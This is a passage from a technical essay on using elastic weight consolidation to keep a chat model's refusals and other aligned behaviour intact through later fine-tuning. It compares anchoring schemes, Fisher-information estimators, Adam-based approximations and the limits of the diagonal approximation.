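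The last row is more encouraging, because an estimate of 2 to 1, when the true ratio is 100 to 1, still cuts the damage by more than a third compared with L2-SP. With only two weights, the estimates must rank them correctly but can be far off on the ratio. A language model has billions of weights, so the estimates will certainly misrank some of them. These errors matter if they fall on weights that the new data pushes hard.

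Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single Atari game. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values hurt the score less than equally spread noise, so the estimates contained useful information. They then added noise only where the Fisher estimate implied that the outputs would not change, but this hurt the score as much as the Fisher-scaled noise. They concluded that the method was overconfident that some weights were unimportant. Huszár notes that the Laplace approximation generally tends to be overconfident when the data is finite.

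### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' best-known test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each task they shuffled the pixels of every image in one fixed way, so the network had to learn the digits afresh. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, without returning to earlier data. EWC kept accuracy on the old tasks high while the network learned the new ones, and error rates grew only modestly in longer sequences. Earlier work, which relied on dropout (switching off random units during training) and carefully chosen settings, had managed at most two shuffles. The replication by Loke and colleagues also covered rotated digits.

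The researchers also compared the Fisher values from different tasks to see whether the tasks used the same weights. When they shuffled nearly the whole image, the overlap was small in the early layers, but both tasks still used the layers near the output. EWC works well when the new task can make its changes through weights with low Fisher values. Shuffled images leave a lot of room for this, but fine-tuning a chat model may leave less, since the old and new prompts are in the same language and share most of their processing.

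In the Atari experiments, an agent switched among ten games and could reach a total score of 10 by playing every game at human level. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent forgot each game as it learned the next. With EWC, it learned to play several, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. Besides the EWC penalty, the agent had two other protections against forgetting: a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term memory of recent play for each.

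These results made EWC a standard method. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, still call it foundational and widely used. The evidence for it came from small networks, tasks with clear boundaries, and skills the network had learned thoroughly.

### A third stage, and Huszár's objection

A deployed model is usually fine-tuned more than once. A company might adapt the aligned checkpoint to legal documents, then adapt the result to its own customers. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions of both earlier tasks. They noted that this can be done with either two penalties or one, because the sum of two quadratics is also a quadratic.

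Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice. The second task's solution was found by training with a penalty around the first task's solution, so a penalty centered on the second solution already includes the first task's influence. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and tasks A, B and C have losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², each with a Fisher value of 1. Training on all three together would give θ = 1, the average of their minima at 0, 1 and 2.

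The network first learns A and ends at 0, then learns B with a penalty around 0 and ends at 0.5. If training on C uses separate penalties around 0 and 0.5, it ends at 0.83, which is too close to A. Huszár instead uses a single penalty around the latest weights, 0.5, weighted by the sum of the Fisher values, 2. Training on C then minimizes ½(θ − 2)² + (θ − 0.5)² and ends at exactly 1.

He also derived corrected centers for keeping one penalty per task. In this example, B's center should be 1, where B's own loss is lowest, instead of 0.5. Separate penalties let one remove a task by dropping its term. He acknowledged that a search over the strengths λ might hide the bias by giving later tasks more weight.

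Huszár's argument is correct in Bayesian terms, since each dataset should count once. But if task A is alignment training, the "unwanted systematic bias" he identifies is a bias toward the aligned model, which someone protecting refusals may want to keep.

Agnieszka Grabska-Barwinska, Razvan Pascanu and Raia Hadsell, who co-wrote the original EWC paper, responded to the objection in a paper with Schwarz and colleagues. They adopted Huszár's single penalty but noted that he had reported no experiments and that its effect in nonlinear networks was unclear. They also expected networks trained with it to forget more of the older tasks, because no term would hold the weights near the older solutions. Both versions are still used. Van de Ven follows Huszár, while Wang and colleagues write the objective with one anchor per task. "EWC" can therefore mean either version in a paper with several training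 stages.

### Online EWC and its decay factor

Schwarz and colleagues called their version online EWC. It stores one set of weights and one running Fisher estimate F\*. When training stage k begins, the penalty is centered on the weights θ^(k−1) from the end of the previous stage:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \gamma F^*_{k-1,i}\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{(k-1)}\right)^2$$

After the stage, the running estimate becomes

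$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k$$

F_k is the Fisher estimate from the stage that has just ended, including any overall strength λ. The decay factor γ is below 1, so older stages gradually lose influence. Schwarz and colleagues designed the decay for tasks that recur. Each time a task returns, it adds new Fisher information, and the decay compensates by removing some of the old. They also saw value in forgetting old tasks gradually, since a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity.

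Alignment training usually isn't repeated in this way. During the n-th stage after alignment, its Fisher values are multiplied by γⁿ. At γ = 0.95, the value Schwarz and colleagues chose for one of their tests, this factor is 0.60 in the tenth stage. At 0.7, the lowest value they tried, it is 0.03.

That test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as one task. After one pass through all 50, average accuracy was 26.2% with plain fine-tuning, 67.3% with original EWC and 70.0% with online EWC. After five passes, the figures were 60.7%, 76.0% and 79.2%. Accuracy on the first alphabet, tracked during training on the other 49, did not differ significantly between the two forms of EWC.

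In an appendix experiment, original EWC preserved the first task better than online EWC did, which matters if the first task is the main concern. The experiment used a very small network, trained on five shuffled versions of MNIST with untuned settings, to imitate a problem too hard to learn fully. With long training on each task, online EWC retained the older tasks poorly, though still better than training with no penalty. Original EWC instead had trouble with the most recent tasks.

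Both forms can also make new learning much harder. On Atari games, a network that had already learned other games with EWC reached only about half the score of a network trained on the new game alone. Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of Fisher penalties. But the relative score was about as low after one earlier game (55% for original EWC and 53% for online EWC) as after five (54% and 57%), so accumulation can't explain the initial loss. The strength of the penalty, or the difference between the games, seems a likelier cause.

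### Fixed and moving anchors

In the first fine-tuning stage after alignment, every version of EWC centers the penalty on the aligned weights θ⁰. In the next stage, online EWC re-centers it on the fine-tuned weights, so the penalty preserves any loss of safety from the first stage. The running Fisher estimate still includes the values from alignment, so the penalty on changing important weights remains strong, but it now pulls them toward the fine-tuned model instead of the aligned one.

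Small losses can then add up quickly. Suppose each of n stages moves a weight by d in the same direction. If F stays the same, the penalties under a moving center add up to n · ½Fd². But the weight has moved nd in total, so the damage to the old behavior is n² · ½Fd². After ten stages, the damage is ten times the sum of the penalties.

The table below shows one weight, θ, through repeated fine-tuning. It starts at 0 with an alignment Fisher value of 10, and every later stage has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and a Fisher value of 1. Damage is ½ · 10 · θ².

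| Center of the penalty | θ after 1 stage | θ after 5 | θ after 10 | Damage after 10 | New loss after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at θ⁰, alignment Fisher only | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| One anchor per stage (original EWC) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Latest weights, Fisher values added up (Huszár) | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Latest weights, γ = 0.95 (online EWC) | 0.095 | 0.369 | 0.573 | 1.64 | 0.09 |

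Huszár's version gives the correct Bayesian answer here. After ten stages, the new data has as much total weight as the alignment data, so θ ends halfway between their preferred values. For safety, this is the wrong result, because a developer rarely wants refusals to weaken just because more customer data has arrived. With a fixed center, θ never moves past 0.091, but the loss on the new data stops improving after the first stage. This example is a severe case because every stage pushes θ in the same direction. If successive datasets pushed it in unrelated directions, much of the drift would cancel.

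A fixed center also keeps the Fisher values valid for longer. These values describe the model's sensitivity at the parameters used to compute them. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that online EWC should therefore recompute all of them each time the center moves, which they consider infeasible. A penalty fixed at θ⁰ uses Fisher values computed at θ⁰, so the center and the Fisher values at least come from the same model.

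A developer doesn't have to re-center to save memory, either. On Omniglot, original EWC stored 11.1 million numbers and online EWC stored 446,000, because original EWC kept a separate anchor and Fisher estimate for every alphabet. But the separate penalties add up to a single quadratic centered on the Fisher-weighted average of the old anchors, which takes no more memory to store than online EWC. If only the alignment matters, one checkpoint and one Fisher estimate are enough for any number of stages.

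A fixed alignment anchor does not protect skills learned in later stages. To preserve those too, a developer can keep a permanent penalty around θ⁰ and add an online EWC penalty for the later stages, which requires storing two centers and two Fisher estimates.

The center of the penalty can also move by accident. If a training script uses the run's starting checkpoint as the anchor, each new run re-centers the penalty, in L2-SP as well as EWC. Moving the anchor makes sense after a new round of safety training, once tests show that the new checkpoint refuses and helps at least as well as the old one. The developer should then use the new checkpoint as θ⁰ and recompute the Fisher values there.

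## Estimating the Fisher information of a language model

EWC needs a Fisher value for every weight, and there is more than one way to compute it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe their calculation in detail and released no code, so later researchers wrote their own versions. Van de Ven found several different calculations in use and notes that papers rarely say which one they used. The definition itself is not in dispute. It is the one from the output derivation, written here for a single weight:

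$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^0}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[g_i(x,y)^2\right], \qquad g_i(x,y) = \left.\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta^0}$$

The inner average is over the possible answers y to one prompt x, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and the outer average is over prompts.

### Exact, sampled, empirical and batched estimates

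Suppose there are N prompts, each with a correct answer from a dataset, and the model chooses among C possible answers. The common estimators are:

| Estimator | Formula | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p_{\theta^0}(y\mid x)\,g_i(x,y)^2$ | N × C |
| Sampled | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} g_i(x,\hat y)^2$, with $\hat y$ drawn from the model | N |
| Empirical | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} g_i(x,y)^2$, with y from the dataset | N |
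| Batched | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{batches}}\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{(x,y)\in\text{batch}} g_i(x,y)\right)^2$, for M batches of b examples | M |

The exact estimator computes the inner average in full, and using fewer prompts reduces the computation. The sampled estimator draws a single answer per prompt, which adds noise but is correct on average. The empirical estimator uses the dataset's answer instead. Its defenders argue that a well-trained model's probabilities come close to the true distribution of answers, so the substitution should make little difference.

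The batched estimator averages the gradients of several examples before squaring, so opposite gradients cancel. For two examples with derivatives of 1 and −1, the empirical formula gives 1 and the batched one gives 0. Van de Ven writes the batched formula with a sum, but training code usually averages. He suspects that this version arose because PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version, so it is probably the most common one in published results.

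### When the answer is a sequence of tokens

The Fisher information is defined as an average over all the outputs a model could give, which is easy to compute for a classifier with ten outputs. A chat model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. For whole answers, the practical way to follow the definition is to sample a reply to each prompt from the model and compute the gradient of that reply's log-probability.

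This log-probability is a sum over tokens. One can square the derivative of the whole sum, or square each token's derivative and then add. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that the two agree on average if the model generated the reply:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t d_{t,i}\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_{t,i}^2\Big]$$

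Here dₜ,ᵢ is the derivative of the t-th token's log-probability. Given the text so far, this derivative averages to zero over the model's next-token probabilities, so the products of different tokens' derivatives also average to zero. The two sides can still differ for any single reply. Squaring the summed derivative once per reply takes one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, while squaring each token's derivative separately takes one pass per token and usually gives a steadier estimate.

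The proof does not cover answers from a dataset, because the model did not sample their tokens. If each token of a ten-token refusal has a derivative of 0.1, squaring the sum gives 1, while adding the squares gives 0.1. If the derivatives alternate between 0.1 and -0.1, squaring the sum gives 0, while adding the squares still gives 0.1. Two researchers who both report an "empirical Fisher" may therefore have quite different numbers, depending on which method they used.

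Training code often averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it, which gives short answers more weight relative to long ones. Suppose every token contributes equally to the Fisher information, refusals have 20 tokens and helpful answers have 400. With the summed loss, which matches the definition of Fisher information, a helpful answer counts 20 times as much as a refusal. Averaging divides each derivative by the length T, and its square by T², so a refusal counts 20 times as much as a helpful answer. Someone who mainly wants to protect refusals might prefer this weighting, but it is easy to introduce by accident.

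The loss should also cover only the answer's tokens, since the definition takes the prompt as given. Code that computes the loss on the whole conversation also measures how well the model predicts the user's words. With harmful requests, EWC would then protect the model's ability to predict the text of the request as well as its ability to refuse it. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss only on the reply, including the token that ends it.

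*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) defines a Fisher estimate between the sampled and empirical versions. At each position, the preceding text comes from the dataset and only the next token comes from the model. This avoids generating whole replies, because one pass over a stored answer gives the model's probabilities at every position. But it measures the model's sensitivity on the dataset's wording, and an aligned model may refuse in different words.

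Apart from the batched estimator, all of these need a separate gradient for every example. Researchers often get them by setting the batch size to one, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) avoids this by averaging the gradients of B sampled replies, squaring the average and multiplying by B. The replies are independent and their gradients have an expected value of zero, so the cross terms again vanish on average and the estimate of the diagonal Fisher is unbiased. Batching is therefore valid for the model's own replies, but not for answers from a dataset. Because each batch gives only one square, the estimate is noisier than one from separate gradients on the same prompts.

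*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) tested less compute-intensive random estimators on language classifiers, for which it could also compute the true values. The most accurate estimator was off by about 20% per weight on average. The earlier two-weight example suggests that errors of this size would do little harm to EWC.

Rounding can cause larger errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a running sum of equal terms stops growing after 256 terms because the next one is too small to change the rounded total. Zhang and colleagues ran the model in bfloat16 but accumulated the derivatives in 32 bits.

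### A comparison on image tasks

Van de Ven compared the estimators on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, which each divide ten classes of small images into five two-class tasks. He used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for the digits in Split MNIST and a reduced ResNet-18, without pretraining, for the photographs in Split CIFAR-10. Each network learned the tasks in turn, with a separate output layer for each task. He trained for 2,000 steps per task, repeated each experiment 30 times, and reported the best penalty strength for each estimator.

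| Fisher estimate | Split MNIST accuracy | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy | Split CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.1% | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.9% | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled | 99.1% | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.1% | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched, 128 per batch | 99.1% | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.4% | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven concludes that computing the Fisher information exactly is substantially better on Split CIFAR-10. But the accuracy gap between the exact and empirical Fisher is 1.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the evidence for a difference is modest. All the estimators recovered most of the accuracy that the network lost without a penalty.

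The estimators differed much more in the penalty strength they needed. On Split MNIST, the best λ for the batched estimator was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Much of this gap is probably due to the scale of the estimates. If the gradients in a batch are independent and average to zero, the square of their mean is smaller than the average of their squares by a factor of the batch size, here 128. A λ copied from another paper can therefore make the EWC penalty almost ineffective or so strong that it prevents learning, even if both papers give the same formula for the penalty. Van de Ven advises against copying λ and asks researchers to describe how they compute the Fisher.

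He also recommends using fewer examples before resorting to a cruder formula. Computing exact values from 500 examples lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and added 41 seconds to training, compared with 345 seconds for the full dataset. But each of his tasks had only two classes, so the exact inner average needed just two gradients per image. Only his advice about the number of examples carries over to a language model, where a few hundred may be enough.

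### The objection to the empirical Fisher

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher is misnamed. It is not a one-sample estimate of the true Fisher's average over the model's answers, because the answer it uses comes from the dataset rather than the model. More data therefore does not bring it closer to the true Fisher unless the model's probabilities match those that generated the data.

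The empirical Fisher fails most clearly when the model fits its data well. In regression with squared error, an example with prediction f and error r contributes (∂f/∂θᵢ)² to the true Fisher and r²(∂f/∂θᵢ)² to the empirical one. As the errors approach zero, the empirical Fisher vanishes, while the true Fisher approaches the curvature of the loss. This case is realistic because large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly.

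Kunstner and colleagues also point out that the empirical Fisher matches the true one near a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its size. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum for models with at least 85% accuracy, and close to the true one for a model with 73%. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the empirical Fisher can safely replace the true one.

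Most of their experiments concern optimization, where the algorithm divides the gradient by the Fisher matrix, so very small values produce very large steps. EWC multiplies by the Fisher values, so small ones only weaken the penalty. But they name EWC as a method that others have reimplemented with the empirical Fisher, and their point about well-fitted data applies to it directly. They see little reason to accept the risk, because one sampled answer per input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called the empirical version considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. For a language model, sampling takes somewhat more computation because the replies must first be generated, but the extra is usually small compared with fine-tuning.

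### Why confident refusals can look unimportant

In the earlier one-weight model of refusals, the weight acts as a logit, the score that the model converts into p, the probability of refusal. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance. Averaging the squares over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives the true Fisher value used there, p(1 − p). If the dataset's answer is a refusal, the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². At p = 0.99, the true value is 0.0099 and the empirical value is 0.0001.

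| Probability of refusal | True Fisher of the logit | Empirical Fisher of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

The empirical Fisher is largest for refusals the model has barely learned and almost zero for the ones it has learned best. If the model were equally confident on every example, a larger penalty strength λ could compensate for the small values. In practice, the estimate mixes firm refusals with uncertain choices. For a choice between two equally good words, the true and empirical Fisher are both 0.25, which is 25 times the true Fisher of a refusal with probability 0.99 and 2,500 times its empirical Fisher. A weight that affects only the choice of words would therefore get far more protection than one that the refusal depends on.

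Fisher information can underestimate a weight's importance when the model is confident in its prediction. Liu and Chang identify this as the main defect of EWC and call it gradient vanishing. In a classifier's last layer, the importance of the weights for class k is proportional to (pₖ − yₖ)², where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the correct class has a probability near 1, the importance is near zero for every class. This formula uses the dataset's labels, so it describes the empirical Fisher. Sampling labels from the model only reduces the problem, because the expected value of (pₖ − yₖ)² is then pₖ(1 − pₖ), which also approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues give the general form for a large vocabulary. The true Fisher of a weight at one position is the variance, under the model's next-token probabilities, of the amounts by which the weight moves each token's logit. If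 one token has nearly all the probability, this variance is small even when the weight strongly affects that token's logit.

Even when a small Fisher value is accurate, the quadratic formula badly underestimates the damage from larger parameter changes, as in the earlier example of a nearly certain refusal.

Sampling can also miss the rare replies that contribute most to the estimate. At p = 0.99, on average 99 of 100 sampled replies are refusals, which contribute 0.0001 each. The correct average of 0.0099 comes almost entirely from the one reply that complies, which contributes 0.98. With 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance that no sampled reply complies, and the result then equals the empirical estimate. At p = 0.999, the chance is still 61% with 500 prompts. Computing the first token's contribution over its 20 or so most probable values, instead of sampling it, could reduce this risk because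 refusals often begin with a stock phrase.

The sampling temperature matters for the same reason. Many chat programs lower it or discard improbable tokens to get more reliable text, but this removes the rare replies that the estimate depends on. If the model always picks its most probable reply, the Fisher of the logit at p = 0.99 is again estimated as 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens, as the definition requires.

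This effect makes one finding about safety harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues measured the empirical Fisher on 100 refusals and took its largest eigenvalue for each part of the network, which gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After alignment training, this value was about 100 times smaller in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while a similar measurement on science questions rose 1.2-fold. They conclude that alignment makes the model less sensitive to changes in its weights and that fine-tuning makes the last layers sensitive again.

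Changes in confidence alone could produce much of this pattern. Raising a refusal's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts (1 − p)² by a factor of 100, and lowering it back to 0.9 reverses the change. Changes in confidence don't explain why sensitivity in the middle layers kept falling after fine-tuning, so the account by Guo and colleagues may still be partly right. Repeating the measurement with sampled replies would help distinguish between the two explanations.

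### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit when computing the importance of the weights:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}, \qquad \text{importance of class } k \propto (y_k-\tilde p_k)^2$$

The model's ordinary predictions don't change. In the example with two options, a refusal with probability 0.99 has a reversed probability of 0.01, so its importance is 0.99² = 0.98. A refusal with probability 0.1 has an importance of 0.01. This ranking is the opposite of the empirical Fisher's, so firmly learned answers receive the most protection.

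They tested the method, which they call EWC-DR, on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages without storing old images. In the most favorable case, the network first learned 50 classes from a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then learned 50 more in ten groups of five. Its final accuracy over all 100 classes was 5.8% with EWC and 58.9% with EWC-DR. When the 100 classes came in 20 equal groups, accuracy was 5.3% with EWC and 17.2% with EWC-DR.

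They also trained a model that handles images and text on four question-answering and reasoning tasks in turn. After the fourth, accuracy on the first was 18.7% with EWC and 33.6% with the new method, down from about 68% with both. Accuracy on the fourth task was 59.3% and 59.4%, so retaining more of the first task did not reduce new learning.

These gains are large, but they may partly reflect a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found using the batched empirical Fisher. If they kept its EWC code, the comparison does not show how much reversing the logits would add to a properly sampled Fisher.

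The method also loses EWC's justification, because its importance values no longer approximate the KL divergence from the aligned model. The reversed probabilities still add up to 1, and most of that probability goes to the tokens with the lowest logits, which the model would almost never produce. Liu and Chang expect each wrong class to receive a small share, but in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a few extreme ones might take most of it. The penalty would then protect weights that only keep those tokens improbable. The method is promising for preserving aligned behavior but untested, since their experiments do not include a chat model or refusals.

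### Which examples to use

The outer average determines which behavior EWC protects, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the formula. Alssum and colleagues use harmful prompts paired with refusals as the old task. This data is directly relevant to the behavior at risk but leaves the model's answers to ordinary requests largely unprotected.

Fisher estimates from helpful dialogues have the opposite gap, because weights that matter only when the request is harmful get low values. Weights that matter for fluent, relevant answers get high values, and some of these probably support refusals too, since a refusal also requires understanding the request. Harmless requests that look harmful are a useful addition because the model answers them but is close to refusing.

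Benchmark questions are convenient because they come with short, checked answers. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions from MMLU, as a study of Google's Gemma 2 had done. MMLU suits the paper's aim, which was to change individual facts in chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters while preserving general knowledge. But MMLU contains little about how the model declines a request or sustains a long conversation.

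Someone without the original alignment data can use the model's own replies, but still has to choose the prompts. Zhang and colleagues, for example, sampled replies to 800 mathematics problems, so their Fisher values describe how the model answers mathematics problems. To protect a chat model, one could sample replies to harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts. Some replies to harmful prompts will comply, and deleting them biases the Fisher estimate in the same way as sampling at a low temperature.

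If the examples' Fisher values differ in scale, pooling them all can leave some behavior weakly protected. Suppose weight A matters only for refusals, with a Fisher value of 0.001 on them, and weight B matters only for ordinary answers, with a value of 0.1. If half of the examples are refusals, the pooled values are 0.0005 and 0.05, so the penalty holds B 100 times as strongly as A. Computing separate estimates for refusals and ordinary answers, then rescaling each to the same total before adding them, avoids this. Schwarz and colleagues rescaled their Fisher matrices between tasks for a similar reason.

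A Fisher estimate can also miss tokens that never occur in the data used to compute it. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* reports that in RoBERTa, the embedding weights of such tokens have Fisher values of exactly zero. (A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.) EWC does not penalize changes to weights with zero Fisher values. If the estimate came from English prompts, fine-tuning on text in other languages could therefore change the embeddings of many tokens without penalty. Adding a small constant to every Fisher value, which amounts to a weak L2-SP penalty, extends the penalty to these weights.

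Prompts that resemble the new task are also a poor choice for estimating the Fisher information, because EWC would then hold back the weights that the task most needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for supervised fine-tuning and several forms of reinforcement learning, the average gradient of a weight is at most √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal, where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher value on the new task's prompts. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them. It is therefore crucial to know how much the weights important for refusals overlap with those important for a typical new task, which these experiments do not show.

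The number of examples seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues varied it from 50 to 2,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their combined score for learning new facts and leaving others alone was 87.9 with 50 examples, 88.7 with 500 and 88.4 with 2,000. Giving every weight equal importance scored 87.7, so 50 examples captured only about a quarter of the gain, although Yang and colleagues conclude that 50 retain most of it. Scores varied by about 0.3 between repeated runs, so any exact fraction is doubtful. Several hundred examples look like a sensible minimum. Estimating the Fisher information from 1,000 examples, processed one at a time, took 17.7 minutes on one GPU for a single type of weight matrix in five layers. Covering all the weights would take longer and need far more memory.

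Users do not necessarily have to recompute the Fisher values during training. After 1,000 edits, 72–75% of the weights in the top tenth by Fisher value were still in that group, and recomputing the values after every 100 edits did not improve the results. Zhang and colleagues found that about three quarters of the top 1% remained in the top 1% after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Both results come from models that kept working well, so they provide little evidence about a model that has already stopped refusing harmful requests.

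### Reusing the optimizer's record

Anyone who trains with Adam already has something close to a Fisher estimate. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average v of squared gradients, which it uses to set the size of the steps. At step t, with B examples in the batch, it updates this record as

$$v_i^{(t)} = \beta\,v_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} g_{n,i}^{(t)}\right)^2$$

where gₙ,ᵢ is the gradient of example n. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, propose using v in place of the diagonal Fisher and call it the "Squisher". On small image tasks, it served EWC about as well as the usual empirical Fisher. Computing the usual version took about 1,250 seconds in one of their EWC tests, while loading and rescaling the record took less than one.

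Adam's record of squared gradients differs from the true Fisher in that it uses the dataset's answers and squares the average gradient of a batch. This makes it a batched empirical estimate, with the same problem with confident answers. It also includes gradients from earlier weights. At β = 0.999, Adam's default, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still has 37% of the influence of the latest one. Lowering β to shorten this memory does not necessarily help, since the record worked less well in EWC at β = 0.95. In a separate test on merging models, it also did worse with models that had not finished training.

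The record also differs from the ordinary Fisher in scale. Many uses of the Fisher depend only on its relative values, but in EWC the scale changes the strength of the penalty. Li, Dangel and colleagues got the best results by multiplying the record by the number of examples they used to estimate the ordinary Fisher. They have no formal justification for this factor and suggest it as the starting point for a search over λ.

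For an aligned model, the last training stage determines what the record of squared gradients contains. If that stage was supervised fine-tuning on a mixture with 5% refusals, the record mainly reflects the other 95%. If it was reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization, the gradients come from a reward or a comparison of two answers, so their squares do not estimate the Fisher information of the answers, even approximately. A developer could save a separate record during a supervised stage of safety training, but it would describe the weights at that stage rather than the final checkpoint.

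Developers rarely publish the optimizer's state with the weights, so someone who downloads a model usually has no running average of squared gradients from Adam to reuse. A new Adam run does not help, because its average starts at zero and fills with gradients from the new task. The user can instead hold the weights at θ⁰, sample the model's replies to suitable prompts, square the average gradient of each batch, and multiply by the batch size. This method requires only the released model and a set of prompts, and unlike Adam's average, it estimates the true Fisher at the aligned checkpoint.

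## What the diagonal leaves out, and EWC with LoRA

EWC stores only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which has one number per weight. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The entry for weights i and j is Fᵢⱼ = E[gᵢgⱼ], the average product of their two derivatives. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full matrix has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they would take 128 exabytes, while the diagonal takes 16 gigabytes. Even for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which contains 16.8 million weights, the full Fisher matrix would take 563 terabytes.

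Keeping only the diagonal sets every Fᵢⱼ with i ≠ j to zero. In the Bayesian derivation, this treats the weights as independent, so the best value of one weight never depends on the value of another. Weights in a neural network are rarely independent, because many feed into the same sum.

### Two weights that act together

Suppose two weights have the Fisher matrix

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + 1.9\,\delta_1\delta_2\right)$$

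This is roughly what happens when the output depends on the sum of the two weights. Raising one and lowering the other changes little, while raising both changes a lot. The diagonal gives the same value for both moves:

| Move | Damage with the full matrix | Damage according to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1.95 | 1.00 |

Suppose the new training loss is half the squared distance to a target, and λ = 1. Diagonal EWC moves the weights halfway to the target, whether it is (1, −1) or (1, 1). With the full matrix, they would go 95% of the way to (1, −1), because that move is nearly harmless, but only 34% of the way to (1, 1). The diagonal therefore blocks useful learning when the target is (1, −1), and when it is (1, 1) allows over twice the damage, 0.49 instead of 0.22. Changing λ can't fix both errors, because a larger value reduces the damage but blocks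 even more of the useful learning.

If the weights changed by independent random amounts, the off-diagonal terms would cancel on average and the diagonal would give the right expected damage. But training moves many weights together, and weak interactions then add up. For example, if 1,000 weights each have a Fisher value of 1 and each pair has a correlation of only 0.01, moving them all by the same amount does 11 times the damage that the diagonal predicts.

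Wang and colleagues directly measured the error of the diagonal approximation in an image-generating diffusion model small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in GPU memory. The relative error was close to 1.0, about what replacing the whole matrix with zeros would give. This measure counts every off-diagonal entry, and these vastly outnumber the diagonal ones, so a diagonal penalty may still be useful even though it misses most of the structure.

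A low diagonal penalty also doesn't reliably indicate a good result. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) compares LoRA methods on T5-large, an older language model, by summing the squared weight changes, each multiplied by the weight's diagonal Fisher value. The sum was around 10⁻¹⁰ for one earlier method and between 0.09 and 0.42 for another. The paper's own method had a higher sum than either but better accuracy over the sequence of tasks.

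### Blocks, rotations and low-rank forms

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. In a linear layer, let a be the vector of inputs and h the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight from input j to output i then has the derivative hᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for two weights is an average over four factors, which K-FAC splits into two averages:

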